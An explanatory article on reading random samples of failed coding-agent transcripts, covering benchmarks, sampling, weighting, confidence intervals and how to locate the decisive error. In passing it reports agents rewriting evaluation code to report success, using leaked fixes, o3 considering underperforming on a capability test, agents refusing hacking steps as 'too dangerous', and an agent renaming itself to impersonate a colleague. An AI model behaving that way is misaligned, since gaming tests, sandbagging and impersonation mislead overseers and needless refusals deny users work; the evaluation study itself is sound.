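# Reading random samples of agent transcripts to find out why frontier models fail coding tasks

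## What a transcript records and what a pass rate leaves out

A coding agent is a language model that works on a programming task in a loop, using tools such as a terminal and a file editor. It reads code, runs commands, checks the output and edits files until it submits a result. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading, and usually publish the pass rate, the share of attempts that the grader accepts. A pass rate of 60% doesn't show why the other 40% of attempts failed. To find out, researchers can draw a random sample of the failed attempts, read what the agent did in each, and sort the failures by cause. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) rank this kind of reading above every other activity in evaluation and complain that teams neglect it for ready-made metrics. This is their judgment as practitioners,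 and they offer no measurements to support it. The case for reading attempts is that an agent takes many steps during a task, and the grade records only whether the result passed.

### From task to score

A task usually begins with software that is broken or incomplete. The benchmark's makers put a copy of the code in a container, a sealed-off computing environment with its own files and programs, and write an instruction for the agent. They use hidden tests, which the agent does not see, to determine whether its attempt passes. Many benchmarks also have a reference patch, a human-written code change that the makers treat as a correct solution. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its prompts and tools and limits its time, steps or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

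A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The scaffold sends the model the instruction and a list of tools. The model writes its reasoning and a tool call, such as a command that searches the code for a function name. The scaffold executes the command in the container and returns the output, including any error messages, and the model writes its next step. This repeats for anywhere from a few steps to thousands. When the agent signals that it is finished or hits a limit, the grader runs the hidden tests on the resulting code. In the simplest case, the run scores one or zero.

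The benchmark score is an average over many such digits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, describes the Terminal-Bench score as the percentage of tasks solved, generally averaged over several runs of the whole set. The score measures a model and scaffold together, so the same model can score differently in another scaffold.

### Four benchmarks

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real bug reports and feature requests on GitHub. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers screened for clear instructions and fair tests. It was the standard benchmark for coding agents for some time, but evaluators have been moving to other tests. For example, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a model profile from the independent benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, lists nine tests in the company's November 2026 index, none of them a version of SWE-bench.

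SWE-Bench Pro has longer problems of the same kind. In June 2026 The Decoder reported a score of 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic has since released two newer versions of that model. Agents have taken shortcuts on the benchmark, so its scores need some care to interpret. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents these shortcuts with transcripts and offers a patched version of the benchmark.

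Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work, from software and machine learning to security and hardware. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, the top scores are 67.2% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 65.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 64.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, holds agents to a higher standard. An agent's change must be good enough for a project's maintainers to merge it into their code. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the grading as a mix of hidden tests and a rubric that a maintainer writes. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports scores on version 2.0 of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon, which may explain some of the gap between them.

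### The parts of a transcript

A transcript is the step-by-step record of a run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides it into inputs, execution and outputs, and traces each piece to the component that produced it.

| Part | Who produces it | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Task instruction, constraints, starting files | Benchmark | What the task asked for |
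| Scaffold prompt, tool descriptions, stop conditions | Scaffold | What the agent could do, and for how long |
| Model-level system prompt, if there is one | Model provider | Standing instructions that may clash with the task |
| Reasoning and plans | Model | Which diagnosis the agent was pursuing |
| Tool calls | Model | Which files it read, ran and changed |
| Tool results and error messages | The benchmark's container, by way of the scaffold | What each action led to |
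| Final submission | Model | The code that reached the grader |
| Grader's input, criteria and decision | Benchmark | Which check the run failed |

Real transcripts are often less complete. A model's instructions come from several places, and Kirgis and colleagues warn that it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. They also want the record to include the grader's input, criteria and decision. Without these, a reader studying a coding failure may be unable to tell a wrong fix from a sound one that the tests rejected. Access also varies. SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to release transcripts alongside scores, whereas Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private so that they don't leak into training data.

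In an invented example, a program exports invoices to a spreadsheet, and customers in Tokyo complain that every date is one day early. This happens because the program converts midnight in Tokyo to Greenwich time, which is still the previous afternoon, before dropping the hour. The issue also includes a request for an error message when the time zone in the settings does not exist. Agents attempt the task in three runs.

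In the first transcript, the agent attributes the error to the function that formats dates and changes it to add a day. The date is now right for Tokyo but wrong for New York. The hidden tests check both cities, so the run scores zero.

In the second, the agent finds the faulty conversion within a few steps. But the scaffold's editing tool depends on a program that isn't installed in the container, so every edit fails with "command not found". The agent keeps trying until it reaches the step limit, and it scores zero because it hasn't changed anything.

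The third agent fixes the conversion and adds the error message, "Unrecognised time zone". It also scores zero, because a hidden test requires the exact words "Unknown timezone", which appear nowhere in the instruction.

The pass rate is 0% for all three runs, but each calls for a different remedy. The first agent needs to get better at diagnosis. The second needs a working container, although a more resourceful agent might have written the file through the terminal, so the blame is debatable. In the third case, somebody should correct the test, and the existing run could then pass without the agent doing anything new. Under the versioning scheme that Terminal-Bench's developers adopted with 4.0, a change to the grading program means only regrading the runs already on file, while a change to the agent's environment or prompt means running everything again.

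*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task from the benchmark's first version in which the agent had to write a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning in a codebase. For warnings that ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and sent the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The user would see the same text either way, but the run failed because the maintainer required the whole message to go through the function before merging. If someone later redirects LOG_WARNING elsewhere, the agent's version will split each of these messages in two. The instruction asked for the function in every instance of a warning and did not mention messages of several lines. A reader who wants to know whether the model can write working code would find the zero misleading, while one who wants to know whether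 it writes code that others can maintain would find it fair, but neither could judge this from the score alone.

### Three inferences from one number

Suppose a company reads that an agent solves 65% of a benchmark and gives it access to the company's code. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the company is inferring that the score reflects the agent's capability, that this capability will carry over to real work, and that the agent will do the work without causing harm. Any of these inferences can be wrong without the score changing.

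A pass rate can be too high or too low. Some agents on SWE-bench had access, through the version history, to later code that already contained the fix. On other tests, agents have rewritten the evaluation code to report success. Errors in the tests can also lower scores. A scoring bug on HCAST, a set of software tasks from the evaluation group METR, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, and researchers at the laboratory Transluce raised results on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.

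For the second inference, the strongest evidence on coding comes from another METR study, which found that maintainers would decline to merge about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass. Many of those solutions fell short on readability, code quality or the project's standards. Kirgis and colleagues add a case of their own from τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service desk. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had roughly equal scores, but the simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often, a difference that an airline comparing only the scores would have missed.

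The third inference concerns how an agent reaches its result. The grader gives a zero both to an agent that fails because of a small syntax error and to one that fails because it deletes an entire branch of the project's version history. A pass can also leave out important behavior. Kirgis and colleagues cite transcripts in which OpenAI's o3 model considered underperforming on a test of its abilities before giving an honest answer.

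The line between the first two inferences depends on what the evaluator set out to measure. A token limit that cuts an agent off early spoils a measurement of how good it is at hacking in general. But if the aim is to test one model with one scaffold on one budget, the limit is part of the design, and it causes a problem only when somebody applies the result to a different budget.

Most of this evidence consists of individual cases, which Kirgis and colleagues gathered by reading hundreds of transcripts and checking the patterns they found against published evaluation reports. The evidence shows that each inference has failed in practice, but not how often that happens on coding benchmarks generally.

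### Would better benchmarks make reading unnecessary?

Most of the examples involve faulty measurement. Kirgis and colleagues accept that a well-built benchmark could in theory avoid these faults, with no fix left in the version history and no bug in the grader. But they argue that in practice tasks are getting longer and success harder to define, and that even rigorous evaluators cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will discover.

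Terminal-Bench shows that repairing a benchmark can remove a whole class of misleading failures. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* counts 28 of 89 tasks repaired in one revision. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers fixed another 19 tasks, removed eight and gave every task a time limit of eight hours, after which frontier models rarely or never ran out of time. But the developers learned of the faults from users' reports and their own leaderboard runs, which means they relied on watching agents attempt the tasks. The errors that still interrupt runs are largely refusals and outputs that exceed the token limit, neither of which is a mistake in the code. FrontierCode's makers went further before release by having each task's author try to cheat the grader with a deliberately bad solution, and then try to get an unusual but valid solution past it. Even so, Lu and colleagues used transcripts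 to estimate how often the finished grader was wrong. Better benchmarks seem to come partly from reading transcripts, so they are not a good reason to stop reading them.

The other objection is that only outcomes matter. On this view, reaching the goal by an unexpected route is also a form of ability, and evaluators should not prescribe the route. Separate tests can cover safety and everyday usefulness. Kirgis and colleagues answer that this confuses evaluation with deployment. A benchmark is a sandbox meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and whether a success would survive a small change of scaffold or environment depends on how the agent achieved it.

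For some purposes the objection is right all the same. A team that will use the same scaffold on much the same tasks, and that checks every result anyway, may need nothing beyond the ranking. It has less force when applied to failures. An unexpected route to a correct answer still delivers the answer, whereas a zero delivers nothing, and the developer who wants fewer of them has to know whether to change the model, the scaffold or the test. (A third objection, that automated readers bring the same problems back one level up, becomes pressing only when language models do the reading.)

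### A random sample against a collection of anecdotes

How much evidence a reader needs depends on the claim. Kirgis and colleagues note that a few confirmed incidents may be enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases, and the evaluator's main concern is to avoid missing any. The evaluator who wants to say how much a failure mode (a recurring way in which runs fail) lowers a score needs its prevalence, the share of a stated set of runs that show it, and then false alarms matter as much as misses. Kirgis and colleagues advise calculating prevalence separately for passed and failed runs. If agents take forbidden shortcuts almost only in runs that fail anyway, the shortcuts do little to inflate the score.

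Anecdotes do not show how common a failure is, because people share transcripts that are funny or alarming, or that confirm what they already believed. They rarely post the run in which an agent misread a function at step 6 and spent forty steps building on the mistake. A random sample is as likely to include that run as a spectacular one. It can also reveal causes that no one would have thought to search for.

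In an invented example, an agent fails 400 runs. Someone reads 40 of them, drawn at random, and finds that 14 stalled because the container lacked a program they needed. The best estimate is that 35% of all the failures, about 140 runs, have that cause, so repairing the container becomes the first priority. If the same person had instead heard about five memorable runs with missing programs, those five cases would be equally consistent with the problem causing just over 1% of the failures or 90% of them.

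A random sample often misses rare events. If exactly one of the 400 runs ended with the agent deleting a branch, a sample of 40 has a nine in ten chance of missing it. An evaluator worried about deleted branches would do better to search all 400 transcripts for the command.

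## Choosing which transcripts to read, and how many

A sample describes only the set of runs it was drawn from, called the population. An auditor has to define the population before sampling, because the same agent can seem to fail for different reasons depending on which runs are included.

### Defining the population

The definition of the pool of failures to sample from includes the model, the scaffold, the tasks and the number of attempts at each task. If an auditor pools 60 failures from a stronger agent with 180 from a weaker one, about three quarters of a random sample will come from the weaker agent, and the most common cause of failure in the sample may be one that the stronger agent rarely shows. Repeated attempts can also skew the pool, because a task that the agent fails four times appears in it four times.

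Aborted runs, which crash or stop before the agent finishes, are harder to deal with. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 240 Terminal-Bench tasks with 21 combinations of model and scaffold, which should have produced 5,040 runs. But 1,197 runs ended abnormally, mostly because of infrastructure faults, and the researchers excluded them because their transcripts were incomplete and provided little information about the agents. They then kept only the 89 tasks they judged to have full coverage, so that they could compare the 21 systems on equal terms. After removing another 75 failed executions, they had 1,794 transcripts, of which 1,184 were failures.

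Each exclusion is defensible, but together they removed 63% of the tasks. If slow builds or heavy memory use make a run more likely to crash, tasks that involve them are more likely to be missing, along with the mistakes agents make on them. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) has a much smaller gap, covering 9,374 of the 9,500 possible runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

The configuration and task don't always determine whether a run will abort. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports repeated runs of the same configurations on four tasks, in which 42% of configuration-task pairs finished in some runs but not in others. An auditor who drops the unfinished runs can therefore see only part of what an agent does on a task.

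Evaluators treat aborted runs differently. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, counted timeouts and unrecoverable errors as wrong answers, because users would experience them that way. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, removed incomplete runs in their worked example, but they say the choice depends on the goal. For an audit of coding failures, it makes sense to look at why a run stopped. The cause may lie with the agent, as when it keeps restarting the same build until time runs out, or outside it, as when the model's provider has an outage. Whether or not aborted runs are included, the auditor should report how many there were.

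In a hypothetical audit, one agent, meaning one model in one scaffold, attempts 200 bug-fixing tasks four times each. Of the 800 runs, 560 pass and 240 fail. A run that reaches the time limit counts as a failure, and the team repeats any run that an outage interrupts. The team then picks 40 of the failures at random for someone to read.

### Random, stratified and deliberate samples

In a simple random sample, every run has the same chance of being selected. *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of shopping agents, drew 200 transcripts this way from its main evaluation, read them for recurring behaviors, and then tested those observations with targeted analyses.

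To draw a stratified sample, the auditor splits the list into groups, called strata, and picks transcripts at random within each. This guarantees some transcripts from groups that a simple random draw might include few of, such as failures in a rarely used programming language. If the auditor takes the same fraction of every group, the sample keeps the population's proportions.

Deliberate sampling means picking transcripts because some feature makes them look informative. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading transcripts of different lengths, runs that hit a limit or a tool error, tasks where repeated attempts scored very differently, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. They also suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts to get through more transcripts.

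Dubois and colleagues wanted to know why models were doing unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking puzzles. They read low-scoring runs and found agents refusing to take key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". Reading these runs quickly revealed a real cause of failure, but it could not show how common refusals were across the whole evaluation. The researchers warn that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence.

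The same limit applies to *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026), which tests agents on code rewritten to look different but behave the same. A language model screened 115 failed runs for signs that the rewriting had contributed to the failure, and people used its output to choose eight for full review. Those eight runs can show how rewriting misleads an agent, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

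| Sample of 40 failures | Example from the invented audit | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Any 40 of the 240 | An estimate of how common each failure mode is, with a margin of error |
| Stratified | 20 of the 30 that hit the time limit and 20 of the other 210 | Estimates for each group, and for all 240 after weighting |
| Deliberate | The 40 longest | Evidence that a failure mode exists and what it looks like |

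An auditor can use more than one of these, as long as the hand-picked transcripts stay out of the percentages. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on office and software tasks, added 676 runs to its main samples to allow comparisons and fill gaps in coverage, but left them out when calculating how often errors occurred.

### Weighting an uneven sample

In the stratified example above, the auditor reads two thirds of the failures that hit the time limit but less than a tenth of the others. Suppose that in 12 of the 20 time-limit transcripts and 2 of the other 20, the agent keeps repeating a command that has already failed. The raw share is 14 out of 40, or 35%, which is far too high as an estimate for all 240 failures.

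To correct it, the auditor weights each transcript by the number of failures it represents. Each time-limit transcript represents 30/20 = 1.5 failures, and each of the others 210/20 = 10.5. The estimated total is 12 × 1.5 + 2 × 10.5 = 39 failures, or about 16% of the 240.

After the correction, each transcript from the larger group has a large effect on the estimate. One more case there would raise it from 16% to 21%. This makes the design slightly less precise here than a simple random sample of 40, but it is worth using if the auditor particularly wants to understand the runs that hit the time limit.

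Weighting made a similar difference in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. Skills with scripts made up 11.5% of the population, but the researchers raised them to 40% of the sample to see enough flaws in code. Weighting lowered the rate of vulnerable skills from 38.7% to 27.3%. An automated detector run on the full set found 26.1%.

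Yao and colleagues sampled 80 runs for each pairing of model and scaffold on their general tasks, 20 with full credit and 60 without. One pairing had earned full credit on 49 of its 274 runs and another on 98, yet each contributed 20 full-credit runs to the sample. They recorded each run's chance of selection, so the results can be weighted, but their published error counts are not. They found verification errors, such as claiming a check that the evidence contradicts, in 948 of the 5,600 sampled runs, but they point out that such counts do not estimate how common an error is across the benchmark.

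### The chance of seeing a failure mode at all

If a failure mode has prevalence p, a randomly chosen failure lacks it with probability 1 − p. The chance that all n transcripts in a sample lack it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 40 transcripts and a prevalence of 5%, this is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%.

| Prevalence | 20 transcripts | 40 transcripts | 100 transcripts | 200 transcripts |
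|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 64% | 87% | 99% | over 99% |
| 2% | 33% | 55% | 87% | 98% |
| 1% | 18% | 33% | 63% | 87% |

A sample of 40 will therefore probably include any failure mode that accounts for at least 5% of failures, but it will miss a 1% failure mode two times out of three. The formula assumes a very long list. When the auditor draws 40 of only 240 failures, without repeats, the chance of including a 5% failure mode is slightly higher, about 89%.

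A reader who sees a problem only once may also not recognize it as a pattern. If a failure mode occurs in 5% of transcripts, the chance that at least two of the 40 show it is only 60%, and at 2% prevalence it is 19%. Many of the problems that appear only once in an audit of this size could recur in a larger one.

### Putting a margin around a percentage

Suppose the agent misdiagnosed the bug in 12 of the 40 transcripts. The best estimate of the prevalence is 30%, or 72 of the 240 failures, but another random 40 might have contained 9 such transcripts or 15. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If auditors repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true prevalence.

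The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. It contains every prevalence p that lies close enough to the observed share to be a plausible source of it:

|0.30 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/40)

Misdiagnosis could plausibly account for anywhere from about 18% to 45% of the failures. It is clearly a major cause, but the auditor can't say whether it explains a fifth of them or two fifths. The sample doesn't reliably rank the causes either. If misdiagnosis appears in 12 transcripts and another cause appears in 8 others, the two may well be equally common, because two equally common causes would split 20 transcripts at least as unevenly as 12 to 8 about half the time.

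Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a simpler formula, which uses the observed share under the square root in place of p. Here it gives 16% to 44%, so the choice of formula hardly matters, but it matters more for rare failure modes. If one transcript in 40 shows a problem, the simpler interval runs from −2% to 7%. If none does, the interval is 0% to 0%, even though the problem could still occur in transcripts the auditor hasn't read.

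*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such formulas on simulated benchmarks with known true scores. Even with 100 questions, the simpler formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for anything under a few hundred data points, which includes most manual audits.

When a failure mode does not appear in the sample, the detection formula gives an upper limit on its prevalence. The limit is the prevalence at which 40 transcripts in a row would lack it only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^40 = 0.05 gives p = 7.2%. The limit is slightly lower when the 40 are drawn without replacement from only 240 failures, so if they contain no deleted branches, about 15 of the 240 could still involve one.

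### Several failures of the same task

So far, each transcript has counted as a separate piece of evidence. That works if the auditor only wants to describe the 240 failures on the list, because each had the same chance of selection. But most auditors want to know how the agent fails on tasks of this kind, including ones outside the benchmark. The tasks are then a sample too, and two failures on the same task are partly the same evidence. They share code, an instruction and tests, and an agent that misreads a confusing function on one attempt is likely to misread it on the next.

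The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of transcripts per task and ρ measures how alike transcripts of the same task are. A second failure of a task is as informative as a failure of a new task if ρ is 0, and adds nothing if ρ is 1. Suppose the 40 transcripts are two from each of 20 tasks, and ρ is 0.6. The design effect is then 1.6, so the sample is as informative as 40/1.6 = 25 independent transcripts, and the interval for misdiagnosis widens from 18–45% to about 16–50%.

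A simple random draw would usually contain fewer pairs. If the 240 failures came from 80 tasks with three failures each, 40 random transcripts would cover about 34 tasks and give about as much information as 33 independent ones. In *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, a batch of 32 transcripts covered 26 tasks, 16 of which had already appeared in earlier batches.

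The value of 0.6 is an assumption. Mustahsan and colleagues measured a similar quantity on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and found values from 0.30 to 0.77 depending on the model and question difficulty. With two transcripts per task, 40 transcripts would be equivalent to about 31 independent ones at the lowest value and 23 at the highest. However, they measured whether repeated runs had the same result, not whether failed runs had the same cause, so the right value for a coding audit could lie outside this range.

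Ignoring the problem can make results look much more precise than they are. In one of Miller's examples, a reading test with several questions on each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples, even the standard adjusted intervals contained the true value too rarely.

Reading transcripts from more tasks is better than reading more transcripts per task. Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of runs, the error shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In their example, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. An auditor could read one failure from each of 40 tasks, but a task with four failures would then have the same chance of selection as a task with one. To describe the failures as a whole, the auditor would need to weight each transcript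 by its task's number of failures.

### How many transcripts are enough?

There is no standard number of transcripts to read. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* tells evaluators to inspect at least a few by hand. Dubois and colleagues list the sample size needed to validate a scanner (an automated reader) as an open question.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) give some of the most concrete figures in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They looked for violations, such as leaked answers and broken tools, in both passed and failed runs, but the same reasoning applies to any failure mode. Their calculations also allow for readers who miss violations.

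Their lowest target is about 75 transcripts, which is enough to rule out a violation rate of p = 5% or more if a human reader finds nothing. They assume the reader catches s = 80% of violations. At a 5% violation rate, the reader then finds a violation in a random transcript with probability ps = 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and finds none in n transcripts with probability (1 − ps)^n = 0.96^n. That probability falls below 5% at n = 74. A perfect reader would need 59 transcripts, and a scanner that catches half of the violations would need 119, which the researchers round to 120.

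For a stricter limit of 2.5%, their appendix gives 99 transcripts for a perfect reader and 199 for the weak scanner. These figures seem too low, because the formula gives 119 and 239. The published figures match a limit of 3%.

If the reader in the hypothetical audit also catches 80% of cases, finding no deleted branches in 40 transcripts is consistent with a prevalence as high as about 9%, rather than 7%.

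Estimating a rate takes more reading than ruling one out. Mohl and colleagues suggest reading about 200 transcripts, which gives a margin of less than 5 percentage points if the true rate is below 10% and about 8 points if it is 40%. These figures assume that the transcripts are independent and that there are no false alarms, because a person confirms every finding. They suggest that assuming independence might make their intervals too wide where tasks are closely related. But the design effect implies that the intervals would be too narrow, because similar transcripts provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

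The most demanding target is 100 confirmed violations, which Mohl and colleagues wanted so they could measure how many a scanner catches. If 10% of transcripts contain a violation, someone has to screen about 1,000 to find that many. To save effort, the team aimed to read 25 transcripts that their scanners had flagged and 25 unflagged ones from each benchmark, and then weighted the results. They still fell short, with 62 confirmed cases of leaked answers and only 10 of broken tools. In the invented audit, reading all 240 failures would give only 24 cases of a failure mode with a prevalence of 10%.

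## Reading one failed run and locating the error that decided it

The reader goes through the sample one transcript at a time, looking for the decisive error, the step that in hindsight made the run certain to fail. This is often not the most obvious mistake, so the order in which the reader goes through the parts of a transcript matters.

### The order of reading

A reader should begin with what the agent saw: the instruction, the scaffold's prompt and the list of tools, but not the hidden tests. Someone who starts with the tests can easily blame the agent for missing a requirement that nobody gave it. The reader should also check at this stage that the transcript is complete, since Kirgis and colleagues name missing context as the most common obstacle to analyzing transcripts.

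The reader next looks at the final code change and the tests it failed, then compares the change with the reference patch, which is one correct solution. The reader goes back to the first step only after seeing all three, and then reads forward, noting the first wrong belief the agent acted on and what the agent could have known at that point.

In the first run on the invented invoice program, which shows dates a day early in Tokyo, the agent's final change adds a day in the function that formats dates. The failing test checks a date in New York, and the reference patch changes the time-zone conversion. This shows that the agent changed the wrong function, but not why. If the agent opened the file with the conversion at step 3 and wrote at step 5 that the formatting function must be off by one, its first wrong belief is at step 5, when it already had the code that contradicted that belief.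 If it never opened that file, the error was that it stopped searching too soon, which needs a different remedy.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that such notes record the first upstream action, the change it caused, and the dependency that carried the error to the result. In this run, those are the choice of the formatting function, the added day, and the exports that use the function. A second reader can then challenge each link separately. For long transcripts, the practitioner's guide *Error analysis to find failure modes* (2025) recommends noting the first upstream failure without worrying about why it happened. That is enough to sort failures initially but not to choose a remedy.

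The reference patch can make the decisive error harder to find. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) tested a language-model tool that looks for this error in failed coding runs. On 102 runs that people had labeled, it found the exact step in 52.0% without the patch and 49.0% with it. The difference is only three runs, but the researchers suspect that the patch draws attention to code edits and away from earlier mistakes. In 41% of the runs, the decisive error came while the agent was still looking for the code to change. Simpler methods of reading the transcript did better with the patch, and a person who doesn't know the codebase will probably need it too.

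### Why the last error message is often a symptom

In one run from Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 has to build a website inside a git repository, a folder with version history. At step 2 it runs a command meant to find the repository and move into it. The command prints nothing and leaves the agent in the same directory. The agent assumes the command worked and writes every page in the wrong place. When it tries to record the work at step 23, git returns the error "not a git repository". The agent's mistake was not checking the result of the command at step 2, but a reader who starts from the error message might conclude that it forgot to create a repository.

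The end of a run can be even less informative. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) would have the reader mark the step that led into such a loop, not the repetition itself.

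Wang, Wen and colleagues also had Claude label 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them on general questions rather than code. The error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run's length later. In 72% of the runs, something in the transcript contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These contradictions are worth looking for because they show what the agent could have known.

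*FALAT* (2026) sorts the steps around a suspected error into four roles to separate causes from consequences. A root cause introduces the error, propagation carries it forward, and a symptom reflects it without adding to it. A contributing step is a separate error that would not have made the run fail on its own. In the website run, step 2 is the root cause, the pages written in the wrong directory are propagation, and the refused commit is a symptom. For a second reading, *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) adds the questions of whether a later step fixed the candidate error and whether an unbroken path leads from it to the failure. Both sets of instructions were written for language models, but they work just as well for people.

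### Which step counts as decisive?

Wang, Xie and Huo call a step decisive if replacing it with a better one, while keeping everything before it, would have led to success. They look for the earliest such step. This definition alone would pick step 1 in nearly every run, because one could replace the agent's first action with the complete correct fix. Readers also need a rule for what counts as an error. In this study, a step counts as an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, not when it is merely considering a wrong hypothesis.

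Two experienced developers independently applied this rule to all 102 runs. Their agreement was 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then picked 30 of the runs at random, replaced the marked step in each with a corrected one, and let the agent continue, and all 30 runs passed.

That is good evidence that the marked steps mattered, though the researchers had kept only runs with exactly one failing test, which are easier to trace to a single mistake. They also report no control in which the agent continued from its original step, so some of the 30 might have passed on a second attempt anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026) included such a control in *ReplayRCA*, a study of simulated office work. They asked 13 models to repair each of 62 failures by changing one action. For five of the failures, no model found a repair, either because the right change was hard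 to find or because no single change would have been enough.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, use a stricter definition, under which a decisive step puts the goal out of reach. They replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and found such a step in only 66. In the others, the agent stopped while success was still possible, and the point where it gave up was labeled decisive by convention. Many coding failures are probably similar, since an agent can usually undo an edit. In those runs, the decisive error is the mistake the agent could have recovered from but didn't.

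Readers should agree on what counts as the deciding error before they compare notes. Wang, Wen and colleagues could check 88 of their runs against human labels, and in 37 of them the error they found came before the step that people had marked as decisive. The people had marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, while the researchers wanted the earliest error that led to it, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

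Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript can never distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. They want researchers to restore the run at an intermediate point, change one thing and let the agent continue. But restoring a run exactly is difficult. In a test environment whose tools failed at random, they restored 24 saved states and checked whether the agent's run continued as it had originally. It diverged in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time, because the saved states didn't record the random number generator's position in its sequence. Without a replay, identifying the decisive error remains a judgment that other readers can dispute.

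### Three points in 1,184 failed runs

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao and colleagues applied this kind of reading to 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench runs. The runs came from seven models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B. Each model ran in three scaffolds, MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus2. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people reviewed each failed transcript and settled the final version. Agreement between the two reviewers ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label. If both worked from the same draft, the draft may have raised their agreement.

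The researchers marked three points in each failed run. The median run lasted 27 steps, and its decisive error came in the first third.

| Point | Definition | Median step | Website run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The error that determined the eventual failure | 7 | 2 |
| Point of no observed recovery | The point after which the agent never gets back on track | about 12 | 6 |
| First visible sign | The first observable evidence that something is wrong | about 16 | 23 |

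The second point describes what happened but does not prove that recovery was impossible. The first visible sign can come before that point or never appear, and the median of 16 covers only the runs that had a visible sign.

Within a run, the median gap between the first two points was one step, so the typical agent had little time to correct itself, even though the medians for the two points are five steps apart. There was no gap in 39% of runs, and the gap was longer than ten steps in 239 runs.

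The website run also shows why the raw record is worth checking. At step 6 the agent runs two git commands, and the published excerpt shows no output from either. Outside a repository, such commands normally produce the same error that appeared at step 23. If they did so here, the first visible sign of the problem came 17 steps earlier than the label indicates.

### Causes, recovery and differences between systems

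Zhao and colleagues assigned each decisive error a single cause. In the largest group, which they call epistemic errors, the agent had or could have obtained the information it needed but misused or ignored it.

| Group | Cause of the decisive error | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | Acted on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| | Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
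| | Misread output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acted before making basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence (32.8%) | Lacked necessary knowledge | 24.0% |
| | Chose a reasonable plan but executed it badly | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Met an external obstacle | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

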